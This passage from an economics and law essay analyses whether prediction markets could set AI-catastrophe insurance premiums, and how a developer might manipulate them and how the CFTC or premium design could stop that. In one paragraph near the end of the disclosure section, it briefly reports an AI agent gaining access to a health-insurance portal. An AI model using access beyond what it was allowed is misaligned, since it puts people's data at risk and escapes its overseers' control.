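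which is about 0.5% here. This is the cautious bettor of the earlier calculation, in which buying $56 million of YES took a combined wealth of about $11 billion.

A trader with $10 million would stake about $50,000, so correcting the price would take about 1,100 such traders. Each would roughly double her wealth if the catastrophe happened. But the bet is so risky that, under the Kelly rule, it is worth only about as much to her as a certain $19,000. That has to cover the time she spends studying the contract, the exchange and the state of AI safety.

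A single investment fund with $11 billion could provide all the money needed to correct the price and lose only half a percent of its assets in a normal year. But its manager would have an 82% chance of losing the stake every year for twenty years. Some funds might accept this, since they specialise in insuring clients against crashes and expect regular small losses, but most managers have to justify their results to clients much sooner than that.

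### Would the contract pay after a catastrophe?

The calculation so far assumes that a winner collects her dollar and can spend it. A buyer who doubts this should value YES at

value = risk × chance of being paid in usable money.

If that chance is one half, a contract on a 1% risk is worth half a cent, and nobody who thinks the risk is 1% would expect to gain by buying at that price. The price would settle there even if the developer did nothing to lower it, and the government would collect $500 million for cover that costs it $1 billion on average.

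With a 75% chance of usable payment, the price would settle at 0.75 cents, and the government would be $250 million short before the developer sold any contracts. Pushing the price down to half a cent would then save the developer only another $250 million. Doubts about payment make manipulation less profitable, but only because they have already lowered the premium at no cost to the developer.

These doubts should depend on the kind of disaster. A loss of $100 billion need not stop an exchange from paying. Aeon's *What is the real cost of betting on weather catastrophes?* puts the property and capital losses from the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 at $76 billion to $131 billion, and financial markets kept working. An AI-driven attack on banks or power grids might do as much damage and also shut down the exchange. Kalshi warns in a regulatory filing that a catastrophic system failure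 could wipe out traders' orders, but the warning does not cover the collateral behind existing contracts.

The forum post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that in the extreme case, human extinction, nobody can win a YES bet, so traders have a reason to bet NO whatever they believe. The post also quotes a Metaculus forecast that an extreme AI disaster would have a 50% chance of wiping out most of humanity, though forecasters disagreed widely. If half the events a contract covered were that bad, the chance of a usable payment could hardly exceed one half. One half seems too pessimistic for the running example, because a contract that pays out at $100 billion of damage would mostly cover much smaller disasters.

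Some buyers might pay more than a YES contract's expected payout. According to AI Frontiers, a serious AI disaster would sharply lower AI companies' share prices. An investor with large holdings in those companies would therefore need money most just when YES paid out. If a dollar after the catastrophe is worth twice as much to her as a dollar now, she would pay up to 2 cents for a $1 contract on a 1% risk.

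### What counts as an AI catastrophe?

Even a working exchange pays only if the event fits the contract's wording. The law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes about $57 million of trading on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show, without a microphone. Although millions of people saw her appearance, the exchanges still had to decide whether it counted as performing.

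Exchanges also make plain mistakes. According to *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*, Kalshi wrongly settled contracts on American football results and paid the winners in full only after an online complaint that eventually got more than a million views. Holders of a contract on an obscure AI incident might struggle to get that much attention.

Most existing contracts on AI disasters are on Manifold, and their terms leave a lot to judgment. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* counts a death only if an AI system was directly involved in the events that led to it, and leaves borderline cases to the market's creator or the site's moderators. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* requires the AI to be the primary cause, with legal or moral fault as a suggested test. Under these terms, damage from the collapse of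 an AI-designed bridge counts if no human reviewed the design, but may not if a human engineer did.

Manifold's market *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* goes further and excludes incidents in which the operators knew about the risks and ignored them. Under this rule, a trader who correctly predicted a disaster from published warnings could lose her bet, because the same warnings would show that the operators knew about the risks.

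Finding the cause also takes time. AI Frontiers discusses this problem for bonds, which can pay out accurately but slowly after a court ruling, or quickly after a measurable event that may miss real catastrophes or include false ones. An annual contract has less time to wait. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the terms of a contract on whether a leading AI company pauses research for safety reasons, disregards any revision that the named sources make after the contract expires. Under the same rule, holders of YES would get nothing if investigators took two years to trace a blackout to an AI system.

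If one real catastrophe in five did not count for reasons like these, and a winner had a 90% chance of receiving usable payment, a $1 contract on a 1% risk would be worth 0.72 cents. A buyer at half a cent would expect to gain 44% instead of 100%, and her stake under the Kelly rule would be less than half as large.

### Prices that nobody has a reason to correct

Forgone interest creates another problem, because it falls mainly on sellers. Suppose an exchange pays no interest on collateral and traders could earn 4% elsewhere. A trader who thinks the risk is 1% would buy YES below about 0.96 cents. She would sell it only above 4.8 cents, because selling ties up more than 95 cents for a year. Between those prices, she would not trade. If the exchange paid 3.5%, the range would shrink to about 1 to 1.5 cents.

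Informed traders would leave a much wider range of prices uncorrected in longer contracts. A 1% yearly risk adds up to 9.6% over ten years. With no interest on collateral, a trader who knew this would buy YES below about 7.8 cents and sell it above about 39 cents. A government that read a price of 30 cents as a 30% risk would overestimate the risk about threefold, and no well-informed trader would have a reason to correct the price.

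The developer in the running example can therefore push the price down within this range without informed traders betting against it. If the one-year contract traded at 4 cents, pushing it to 1 cent would save the developer $3 billion and make the price accurate.

A price that high is quite possible, because bettors tend to overpay for long shots. The best forecasters of the 2012 election had to correct for this habit. At half a cent, a $10 bet on YES pays $2,000, which may attract people who like lotteries and have no opinion about AI. Their purchases would cost the developer just as much as those of informed traders. Catastrophe bond yields also suggest that investors charge well above the average loss to take on the risk of rare disasters.

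Overpricing would offset some of a developer's effort to lower the price, but nobody knows by how much for a contract on AI. If enthusiasm for long shots raised an accurate 1-cent price to 1.5 cents and the developer halved it, the price would be 0.75 cents. The premium would then be $250 million too low, compared with $500 million without the overpricing. If everyone knew about the bias, the developer could also defend its trades as a correction.

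### Years without an answer

Traders who misjudge elections find out within months, but those who misjudge catastrophe risk could wait much longer. Suppose one group believes the risk is 1% a year and another believes it is 0.5%. Each year without a catastrophe is slight evidence for the lower estimate, and it would take about 138 such years for the evidence to favour that estimate by two to one. A single catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by the same ratio, but by then it would be too late to charge the right premium.

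Traders who buy YES would lose their stakes on every contract that expires without a catastrophe, so a careful forecaster's record would look much like that of someone who overestimates the risk. She could build a reputation by forecasting more frequent events, such as smaller AI incidents, and use it to persuade investors to back her bets on catastrophe. But skill at forecasting small incidents may not carry over to catastrophes.

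Thin markets on other disasters have had visible failures. Kalshi offered weekly contracts on Covid cases and vaccinations from its launch in July 2021, and they averaged about $8,000 each, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* A contract on Germany reporting more than 35,000 cases traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it paid out. One surprise does not prove that 3% was the wrong price, but the article reports several big misses in these markets. It also reports that no hospital system or disease agency seems to have used the prices, whereas an insurer that tied AI premiums to a market would be using its price.

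### The contracts that exist now

Real-money exchanges seem to list more contracts about the AI business than about AI disasters. Kalshi's pause contract covers xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Polymarket has a contract on an industry downturn, which pays if three conditions, such as a collapse in the price of renting AI chips or the sale of OpenAI, occur within 90 days (Accrue, *AI bubble burst by*). Another Polymarket contract pays only if US prosecutors charge an AI system itself, not the company behind it (Accrue, *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?*).

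The contracts on deaths and damage trade in play money on Manifold. They include *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* that kills at least 500 people, and *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*. The Kalshi figures in the table come from the ClearMarket website.

| Contract | Platform | Price | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI company pauses research for safety reasons before 2027 | Kalshi | 10% (June 2026) | $4 in 24 hours |
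| AI industry downturn | Polymarket | Varies by date | $2.9 million in total, $4,000 in 24 hours (June 2026) |
| AI accident kills 500 people by 2028 | Manifold | 21% (December 2025) | 6 traders |
| Rogue AI kills 1 million people by 2030 | Manifold | 3% (February 2026) | 8 traders |
| Which organisation's AI wipes out humanity | Manifold | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 48%, Google DeepMind 35% | 9 traders |

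Some of these prices mean little. In the last row's market, the prices of all 13 answers add up to 365%, although the main rule assigns responsibility to the single organisation whose system did the most to cause the extinction. In Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, the market's creator calls its early probabilities meaningless because nobody had traded yet. All three Manifold contracts in the table have fewer than ten traders, the minimum for Rasooly and Rozzi's field experiment. Rasooly and Rozzi also found that prices are easier to distort in markets with few traders.

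Kalshi's pause contract also had little trading. Another copy of the listing, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, showed 13% in the same month. ClearMarket listed the total volume as about $5,000, whereas Kalshi's own page of the same title had already shown $27,258 in February, perhaps because the two count volume differently. Either total is a tiny fraction of $56 million.

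Small differences in wording make contracts on an AI pause hard to compare. By October 10, 2026, Polymarket had a contract on whether Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of that month, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported its price. The Kalshi contract counts a pause in any AI research by one of the four companies. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which copied a Metaculus question, required one of three companies to pause all training runs above a certain size, so a trader could not use the price of one to check the other.

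The 1-cent minimum price step in Kalshi's pause contract would also suit a tail contract badly. Under the direct premium rule, each step would change the developer's bill by $1 billion. If the risk were 0.4%, honest buyers would have to bid 1 cent or not bid at all.

The pause contract also has an "accountability level" of $25,000 per member. Traders can exceed it, but the exchange may then question them and tell them to stop buying. In a 2024 filing, Kalshi changed the wording of this level in many of its markets from $25,000 to 25,000 contracts. At half a cent each, 25,000 contracts cost $125, so it would take about 450,000 counter-traders, all staying within that level, to spend $56 million. If the level were $25,000, about 2,200 would be enough.

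These exchanges have plenty of money, but much of it is in sport. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* puts sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Disasters attract much less. According to Aeon, bets on the Los Angeles fires had reached about $1.2 million on Polymarket by mid-January 2025, even though the fires were on the news every day and about as costly as the disaster in the running example.

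Exchanges may not keep larger markets on disasters open. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that a contract on a nuclear explosion attracted close to $1 million of trading within hours before the exchange removed it. In July 2026 Kalshi shelved its plan for contracts on flight cancellations after critics warned that bettors might try to shut down an airport. Fortune's *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with JFK airport wager* (2026) describes a narrower contract that followed, on whether more than half the flights into one New York airport would be cancelled on two October days. A contract on an AI catastrophe would invite the same objections, and traders would have to allow for the chance that the exchange would withdraw it.

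If premiums depended on a market's price, the developer selling contracts to lower that price would give other traders a chance to profit. The contracts above all lack that incentive, so they don't show that such a market would stay thin.

### Who knows the risk?

Traders can correct a price only if they have some idea of the right one. AI companies' staff know the most about their systems' failures and test results, but they may still be unable to tell a 1% yearly risk from a 0.5% one. In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic employees feared their most advanced internal models were too powerful to release, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026). Outsiders could not test those models, so they had to judge the fears from press reports.

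OpenAI bans employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. It fired an employee for breaking this rule, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

There may have been other cases. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), Unusual Whales, a firm that tracks financial data, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around events at OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts had bet more than $309,000 in the hours before the company announced its web browser. Unusual Whales identified suspicious timing but not the people behind the accounts, so some of the traders may have been lucky or have heard rumours.

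Rules like OpenAI's were rare in early 2026. For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor asked more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds, and found that few had explicit rules. Google had no comment. Anthropic, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable rule, though their general confidentiality terms may cover the same conduct.

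Exchanges also restrict who can trade. Kalshi's pause contract bars everyone who works for the organisations it uses as sources, which include the four AI companies, and anyone who holds important non-public information. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have also courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets make prices more informative. If a catastrophe contract had the same ban, the people best placed to correct the price could not legitimately trade. The ban on holders of inside information would also cover the developer, but the developer could gain $500 million by evading it.

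Even an employee willing to break the rules would find a catastrophe contract unattractive. The accounts that bet on the browser could expect to win within hours. Suppose an employee with $2 million learns something that convinces her the yearly risk is 5%, when a YES share costs half a cent. Under the Kelly rule she would stake about $90,000. Even if her estimate were right, she would have a 95% chance of losing all of it, and she would also risk her job.

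Finance professionals, who are most used to exploiting wrong prices, also face limits. *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?* (Haque, 2026) reports that at least half of the largest US banks restrict their employees' personal trading in prediction markets. Reuters' *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say* reports that Goldman Sachs bars staff from contracts tied to financial markets and political events but allows contracts on sport and entertainment, and that Bank of America restricts contracts about companies and the economy. These rules apply to employees' own money, and hedge funds could still trade if they found a market big enough to be worth their time.

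### What developers choose to disclose

Independent evaluators are the best-informed outsiders. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute all test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. AI Frontiers proposes combining results like theirs into a public index of each developer's safety. This index would help counter-traders more than the evaluators' own bets would, because every trader could use it. It would also give the market the kind of outside estimate that seemed to speed up recovery on Manifold.

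Evaluators often depend on AI developers for access to unreleased systems, and a developer can decide which of its own test results to publish, and when. If traders know that it ran ten tests and published seven, they can assume that the other three went badly, so withholding them gains the developer little. If they don't know how many tests there were, the seven good results look reassuring. The developer can then lower the price by withholding bad results, without spending money on trades or leaving a record on the exchange.

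AI Frontiers argues that investors would not buy AI catastrophe bonds unless developers published measures of their risk and accepted outside audits. Traders trying to correct an understated price on an exchange cannot demand such information before they buy, because the sellers are anonymous.

The developer's statements might even settle the contract. Under Kalshi's pause contract, the sources for the outcome are the four AI companies and the *New York Times*. In 2026 the CFTC halted some "mention markets", contracts on what a person will say in public, because their "settlement turns on the discrete conduct of a person". CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* reports that a White House teleprompter operator had made more than $100,000 on President Trump's speeches. If a catastrophe contract relied on a developer's account of whether its system caused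 the damage, traders who had bought YES from that developer would depend on its honesty for their payout.

Outside traders may not know about evidence that bears on the risk. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public did not learn of it until September. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it was the kind of evidence a careful trader would use to estimate the chance of one. If a government had set its premium from the market price in July or August, that price could have reflected the incident only if someone with inside knowledge had traded on it.

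## Would the law prevent or punish it?

If too few traders buy YES to correct a price that a developer has pushed down, the government would have to rely on the law. US law bans manipulating event contracts on registered exchanges. But a case usually depends on proving why someone traded, and a developer that sells YES can say it did so because it believes its systems are safe.

### What the CFTC would have to prove

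The Commodity Exchange Act, the federal law on futures and related contracts, makes it a crime to manipulate the price of such a contract, with a maximum of ten years in prison. The CFTC can also bring a civil case, which requires less certainty. Either way, the government traditionally has to show four things:

- the trader was able to influence the price;
- she intended to create an artificial price;
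- the price was in fact artificial;
- she caused it.

An artificial price is one that ordinary supply and demand would not have produced. It is hard to show that the price of a 1-cent contract is artificial, because nobody knows the true risk and the CFTC therefore cannot point to the correct price. Attempted manipulation is easier to prove, since it requires only the intent to create an artificial price and some step towards doing so.

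Congress added a second route in 2010, which the CFTC put into effect as Rule 180.1. The rule is modeled on the main anti-fraud rule for company shares and bans deceptive or manipulative schemes connected with a contract. The CFTC has to identify a deception, but recklessness is enough, and it does not have to prove that the price was artificial. It would have an easy case against a developer that published false test results while selling YES. If the developer said nothing and traded with real money, the CFTC would have to argue that the trades themselves misled people about what the developer thought the contract was worth.

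Fake trades are easier to punish because the law separately bans wash sales, in which a trader deals with herself or an ally, and spoofing, in which she places orders she plans to cancel. In February 2026 the CFTC's enforcement staff reminded traders that the agency's authority over wash sales, disruptive trading, fraud and manipulation covers event contracts, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. The bans on wash sales and spoofing don't cover a developer that sells YES and keeps the position.

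### Court cases about real trades

Courts have punished people for using real trades to move a price and so change another payment. In 1998 Anthony DiPlacido, a floor trader in New York, traded electricity futures in the last minutes before the exchange set its settlement price. His client held options whose payout depended on that price. The CFTC found that he had paid more than sellers were asking and sold for less than buyers were offering, and it had recordings of his phone calls. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2009. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in 2010 that this was the agency's only successful manipulation prosecution in 35 years.

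The hedge fund manager Neil Phillips held an option that paid $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand. On the day after Christmas in 2017, when few people were trading, he sold more than $700 million for rand until the rate fell below that level. His messages to a bank employee showed that this was his aim. Prosecutors charged him under the newer anti-fraud provision, a jury convicted him in 2023, and the federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction in 2025.

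A lender accused of manipulation won in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001). The lender could take repayment in shares at a discount to the market price, so a lower price brought it more shares, and it sold the same companies' shares short. The appeals court in Philadelphia held that real short sales were lawful, even if they pushed the price down, unless the lender had also deceived the market. The case concerned company shares rather than prediction markets, and a different appeals court held in the same year that a trader's purpose alone can make real trades manipulative.

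In 2018 the CFTC lost a case against the trading firm DRW and its founder, Don Wilson. DRW held interest-rate futures that paid it more each day if the settlement price was higher, and the exchange calculated that price partly from bids. DRW placed more than a thousand bids, almost none of which led to a trade. The judge ruled that the CFTC had to prove DRW intended to create an artificial price, not just to affect the price. He accepted that DRW thought the contract was worth more than its market price and was willing to trade at its bids.

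A developer would rely on the DRW decision. It could say that it knew its systems better than outsiders did, thought a 1% risk was too high, and sold YES until the price looked right. The Phillips defence offered no comparable reason why the dollar should be worth just under 12.50 rand that day.

### How would a developer explain selling YES?

The developer's other interests give it reasons to buy YES. If its system caused a catastrophe, it could face lawsuits for damage above the $100 billion that the government covers, and YES contracts would pay out when it needed the money. Its premium also rises with the price of YES, so buying YES would protect it against a higher premium. Selling YES would add to its losses in a catastrophe.

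The remaining explanation is that the developer believed the price was too high, which can be checked against the interest it gives up. Suppose the exchange pays no interest on collateral and the developer could earn 4% elsewhere. Even if it were certain that no catastrophe would happen, it would come out ahead only by selling YES above about 3.8 cents. So even the most optimistic belief about the risk can't explain a sale at half a cent as an investment.

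If the exchange pays 3.5% interest on collateral, the developer gives up only half a cent of interest. A developer certain of its own safety could sell from 1 cent down to half a cent without losing money, which is the entire price drop in the running example. At the full 4%, it could profit from selling at any price above zero. So interest on collateral makes the manipulation cheaper and the innocent explanation more believable.

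A developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has another reason to sell, because its creditors would bear the loss. This reason would be a defence against a charge of manipulation, but an awkward one to give in public, especially to lenders.

The direction of the trades alone would probably be enough for a regulator to investigate but not for a court to convict. Evidence of how the trades were made would strengthen the case. An investor who thinks YES is overpriced wants to sell at the highest price she can get, so she sells gradually. A manipulator might sell quickly just before the government reads the price, leave a large offer standing at half a cent, or buy the contracts back once the government has set the premium. Internal messages would be the most important evidence. A finance department that had worked out a $500 million saving would struggle to keep every trace of the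 calculation out of its records, though a careful company might arrange the trades in conversation.

The Act allows a civil penalty of up to three times the gain from manipulation. If a court counted the developer's $500 million premium saving as a gain, the maximum penalty would be $1.5 billion, and manipulating the price would be unprofitable on average if the chance of receiving that penalty were more than one in three. It is unclear whether a court would count a smaller insurance bill as a gain, and a regulator with only one price a year and no known true risk to compare it with might well put its chances of winning below one in three.

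Insiders who knew about the scheme would have a strong reason to report it. The CFTC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In 2021 it awarded nearly $200 million to one person, whom press reports linked to the LIBOR investigation of Deutsche Bank. An employee who helped the CFTC collect the maximum from the developer could receive at least $150 million.

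### Would an exchange be allowed to list the contract?

The law may prevent manipulation by keeping the market from existing. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC ban event contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activities, if the contracts are contrary to the public interest. According to WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways from the CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the existing rule, from 2011, treats all such contracts as contrary to the public interest and does not define the activities.

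In June 2026 the CFTC proposed judging the contracts by a set of factors instead. Under its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a contract involves one of these activities if an event in the activity determines whether the contract pays. This definition would cover a contract on whether a terrorist attack occurs, but not one on whether airports tighten their screening.

The CFTC's passage on neutral wording would apply to an AI catastrophe contract. If a contract could pay out because of terrorism, war or assassination, the CFTC would treat it as involving that activity unless its terms exclude that cause. Its example is a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader whom US forces had captured that January, is out of office by some date. He could be assassinated, so the terms would have to limit the contract to causes such as resignation or electoral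 defeat. Terrorism includes politically motivated cyberattacks, so a contract on a state-sponsored attack that shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than a day would count, for example.

A contract that pays whenever an AI system causes $100 billion of damage would probably fall under the rule, because terrorists or an army could use an AI system to cause that damage. The proposal's examples leave some room for argument, though. A contract on how much oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz does not involve war, since it settles on a measurement of shipping, but a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment facilities still work does, since an attack could disable them. An AI contract that settled on insurers' reported losses might resemble the oil contract, but one that settled on whether an AI system had caused the damage would be more like the enrichment contract.

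The proposal describes contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war as "highly likely to be against the public interest". One reason is that people planning an attack could do what the developer does and buy NO to make the event look unlikely, drawing the authorities' attention elsewhere.

An exchange could avoid the problem by excluding terrorism and war from the contract, but the contract would then cover fewer risks than the government does. If a quarter of the 1% risk came from deliberate attacks, an accurate YES price would be 0.75 cents, and the premium would be $250 million too low even without manipulation. The government could also exclude attacks from its cover, but their victims would then lack the protection the scheme was meant to provide.

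If an AI contract does fall under the rule, some of the other factors would help it. The CFTC gives weight to prices that inform economic decisions, such as setting insurance premiums, and to the danger that a ban would push trading to foreign platforms with less supervision. Unclear settlement terms and a particular risk of manipulation count against a contract.

The timing of a CFTC review would be a problem for a yearly premium. The CFTC would have to begin its review within 10 days of the listing and finish within 90, and the exchange could let people trade in the meantime. If the CFTC then banned the contract, the exchange would have to close it, probably by returning what traders had paid. The government would lose the price it had used to set the premium. Congress could prevent this by authorising the contract in the law that created the premium.

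The comment period on the proposal ended on July 27, 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations marked a CFTC prediction-market rule as "concluded" on December 2, according to The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026). Agencies often publish a rule soon after such a review. The Block also reports that the CFTC and the states are still fighting in court over whether state gambling laws apply to these exchanges, and that the dispute could reach the Supreme Court. If the states win, catastrophe contracts could have fewer traders.

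### A test aimed at the result

No listed contract, in those categories or not, may be "readily susceptible to manipulation". Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the CFTC's staff asked exchanges to talk to regulators before opening markets that might fail this test. The staff's advisory focused mainly on contracts whose outcome one person can decide. *Sports Contracts 'Based On Actions Of Single Individual' May Be Manipulation Risk* (O'Boyle, 2026) quotes its warning about sports contracts that depend on a single individual or a small group. The CFTC objected to some "mention markets" for the same reason.

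This test mostly concerns whether someone could distort the result or the data that settle a contract. A developer that pushes the YES price down in March does not change whether a catastrophe happens by December. The contract could therefore pass the test even if its price were cheap to move.

In its March request for public comment, reprinted in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026), the CFTC asked about people who move a prediction market to influence another market. An insurance premium is not a market, but people whose premiums depend on a prediction market's price have the same incentive to move it.

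### Insider trading

Insider-trading law for event contracts is narrow. According to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users*, the offence involves a breach of an existing duty of trust, such as an employee's duty to her employer, so using private information is not itself illegal. Futures markets have always allowed farmers and oil companies to trade on what they know about their own crops and wells, because these businesses created the markets largely to manage their own risks.

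For an AI catastrophe contract, the insider-trading ban restrains employees and outside evaluators but not the developer, the party it most needs to restrain. An employee who buys YES after seeing alarming test results is misusing her employer's information, as is an outside evaluator who tested the system under a confidentiality agreement and trades on the results. The Act separately bars federal employees from trading on non-public information from their work. But the developer owns its test results, so it betrays no one's confidence if it sells YES without publishing them, and the ban does not apply. The CFTC would have to rely on the manipulation rules, which raise harder questions about intent.

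An exchange can go further by contract, as Kalshi did when it barred anyone with important non-public information from its AI pause market. The June proposal gives exchanges a reason to do this, because the CFTC counts such bans as a safeguard for contracts under the public-interest rule. But the CFTC also counts it against a contract if the only people with insight into the event can't legally trade it, because the public then learns little from the price. Excluding the staff of every AI developer would therefore both help and hurt an exchange's case.

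The CFTC has shown that it will pursue insiders. In April 2026 it charged a US service member with using confidential information about the operation against Maduro to trade on an unregistered platform. Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations* identifies the platform as Polymarket and puts the alleged profit at more than $400,000. The service member had a duty to keep the operation secret, and the timing of his bets was suspicious. A developer that sold YES steadily all year would have no such duty, and the timing of its trades would not look suspicious.

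### Who would notice the trades?

On November 23, 2026, the CFTC published a final rule on reporting positions in event contracts. It replaces staff letters that had governed the subject since 2017 with a version of the reporting system for futures (CNA, *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*). Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and the first duties begin on January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Other parts of the rule have later dates, some no earlier than July 26, 2027 (National Law Review, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

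The CFTC's proposed version set the reporting threshold for large traders at 125,000 contracts, or $125,000 of payout. Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets* explains that this was meant to leave out the vast majority of ordinary traders. But for a very unlikely event, 125,000 YES contracts at half a cent each cost $625, so the reports would include many small buyers.

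They would also constrain the developer if it traded under its own name. Pushing the price from 1 cent to half a cent against the automated market maker in the running example takes about 7 million contracts, 56 times the threshold. But the developer could stay below the threshold with a smaller push. If nobody traded the price back up, buying just under 125,000 NO contracts would lower it by about an eightieth and save the developer roughly $12 million, for collateral of about $124,000. The developer could also split the full 7 million contracts among 56 or so accounts that appeared unconnected.

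The futures rules are meant to prevent this by combining accounts under common control and, generally, accounts in which the same owner has at least a 10% stake. They also treat people who trade under an agreement as one trader. An unwritten understanding with a friendly fund would be harder to detect than a subsidiary's link to its parent. A large shareholder in the developer might sell YES without any agreement, because a lower premium would raise the value of its shares.

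Offshore platforms are harder to police. Polymarket's international exchange publishes every trade, but it lists them by digital wallet address, and one person can use many wallets. The CFTC's case against the service member shows that investigators can sometimes identify a wallet's owner, at least when the trader is an American who has made a large and well-timed profit.

Manipulating the price on an offshore exchange might not help the developer much if the premium depended only on the price at a registered US exchange. Traders would earn too little from arbitrage in a tail contract to move the US price toward the false one. Some might still treat the offshore price as information and trade on it in the US. To be sure of changing the premium, the developer would have to trade on the US exchange, which the government oversees and which would have checked the account holder's identity.

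On December 3 the CFTC proposed further rules for exchanges that deal with customers directly, without a broker. The Block reports that they cover misleading marketing, gaps in anti-money-laundering controls, and the separation of customers' money from the clearing house's. Comments are due within 60 days. Better checks on where money comes from would make it harder to trade through a nominee. Separating customers' money would also help counter-traders, who need to believe that a winning YES contract will pay.

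### Could the law simply ban insured developers from trading?

A premium law could make it an offence for an insured developer or its affiliates to sell YES or buy NO on the contract that sets its premium. The government would have to prove only that the trade happened, not intent or an artificial price. Securities law has similar rules. Directors, senior officers and holders of more than 10% of a company's shares may not sell its shares short, and the company can recover the profits they make by buying and selling within six months, whatever their reasons.

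The ban would not need to cover buying YES, which hedges the developer's liability and raises its own premium. But if each developer had its own contract, the law would also have to stop developers from buying YES on their rivals' contracts.

The drawback is that a developer with good news could no longer show it by trading. This is probably a small loss, because a safe developer might need to lock up about $18 billion to prove its safety that way, and it could publish its evidence instead.

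The law could also require each developer to certify every year that neither it nor anyone acting for it had traded against YES. A developer that lied on the certificate to reduce its payment would be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, or $1.5 billion on a $500 million shortfall. The government would no longer need to persuade a court that half a cent was the wrong price.

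Enforcing a ban would still require finding the trades. The ban would not cover a shareholder who acted alone unless Congress extended it to large investors, some of which are index funds that own part of nearly every listed company. It also would not stop a developer from lowering the price by withholding bad test results, since that involves no trade.

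## Can the premium rule be designed so that manipulation does not pay?

Instead of policing trades, the government could write its rules so that a false price saves the developer less or costs more to create. In the running example, the developer spends about $300,000 to save $500 million when nobody trades against it, so making manipulation a hundred times more expensive would still leave it profitable.

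### Averaging the price

Manipulation is cheapest when it is brief. If the government reads the price on a single day and nobody trades against the developer, the developer can sell YES the day before, buy it back the day after, and lose about $760 of interest. Averaging the price over a year would force the developer to keep $6.9 million locked up the whole time, at a cost of about $280,000.

Averaging is more effective when counter-traders are actively trading against the manipulator. They can defeat a year-long push with $56 million of purchases, but need about $430 million to defeat a one-week push. Polymarket's 60-second average also provides some evidence for averaging, though a catastrophe contract would probably have far fewer counter-traders than Bitcoin.

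The averaging should end before the cover begins, because a contract on a fixed year loses value as the year passes without a catastrophe. With a steady risk of 1% a year, the contract is worth half a cent by the end of June, so its average price over the year would be about half a cent even without manipulation. The government could instead average this year's price of next year's contract, but the premium would then be slow to reflect news. If a surprise in July doubled the risk from 1% to 2%, the average would be 1.5 cents, and next year's premium would be $500 million too low.

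The kind of average also affects how hard the rule is to manipulate. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) models a manipulator who pays to move a set of sampled prices. If the cost depends on how far she moves each price, the mean is the hardest average to manipulate, because her cheapest method is to move every price by the same amount. If she pays a fixed fee for each price she moves, regardless of how far, the median is hardest. When both costs matter, the best choice is a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest prices, with more left out as the fixed fee grows.

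Because the cost here is interest, the model supports using the mean rather than the median. The developer can halve the median by holding the price down on only 183 days of the year, for about $140,000, but to halve the mean with a steady push it has to pay for all 365. Under the model, it is also better to give more weight to prices that cost more to move, so a price from a busy weekday would count for more than one from a quiet Sunday night. But the model assumes that prices scatter evenly around the true value, which is impossible for prices near zero.

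### How much manipulation should an average allow?

A rule that removes all manipulation may also remove useful information. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, study this trade-off for benchmarks such as LIBOR. In their model, an administrator averages the prices of many trades and can give each trade a weight that depends on its size. A trader manipulates if, for some size of trade,

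outside stake × weight of the trade > γ × size of the trade,

where the outside stake is her gain when the average moves by one unit, and γ is her loss per unit traded for each unit by which she distorts the price.

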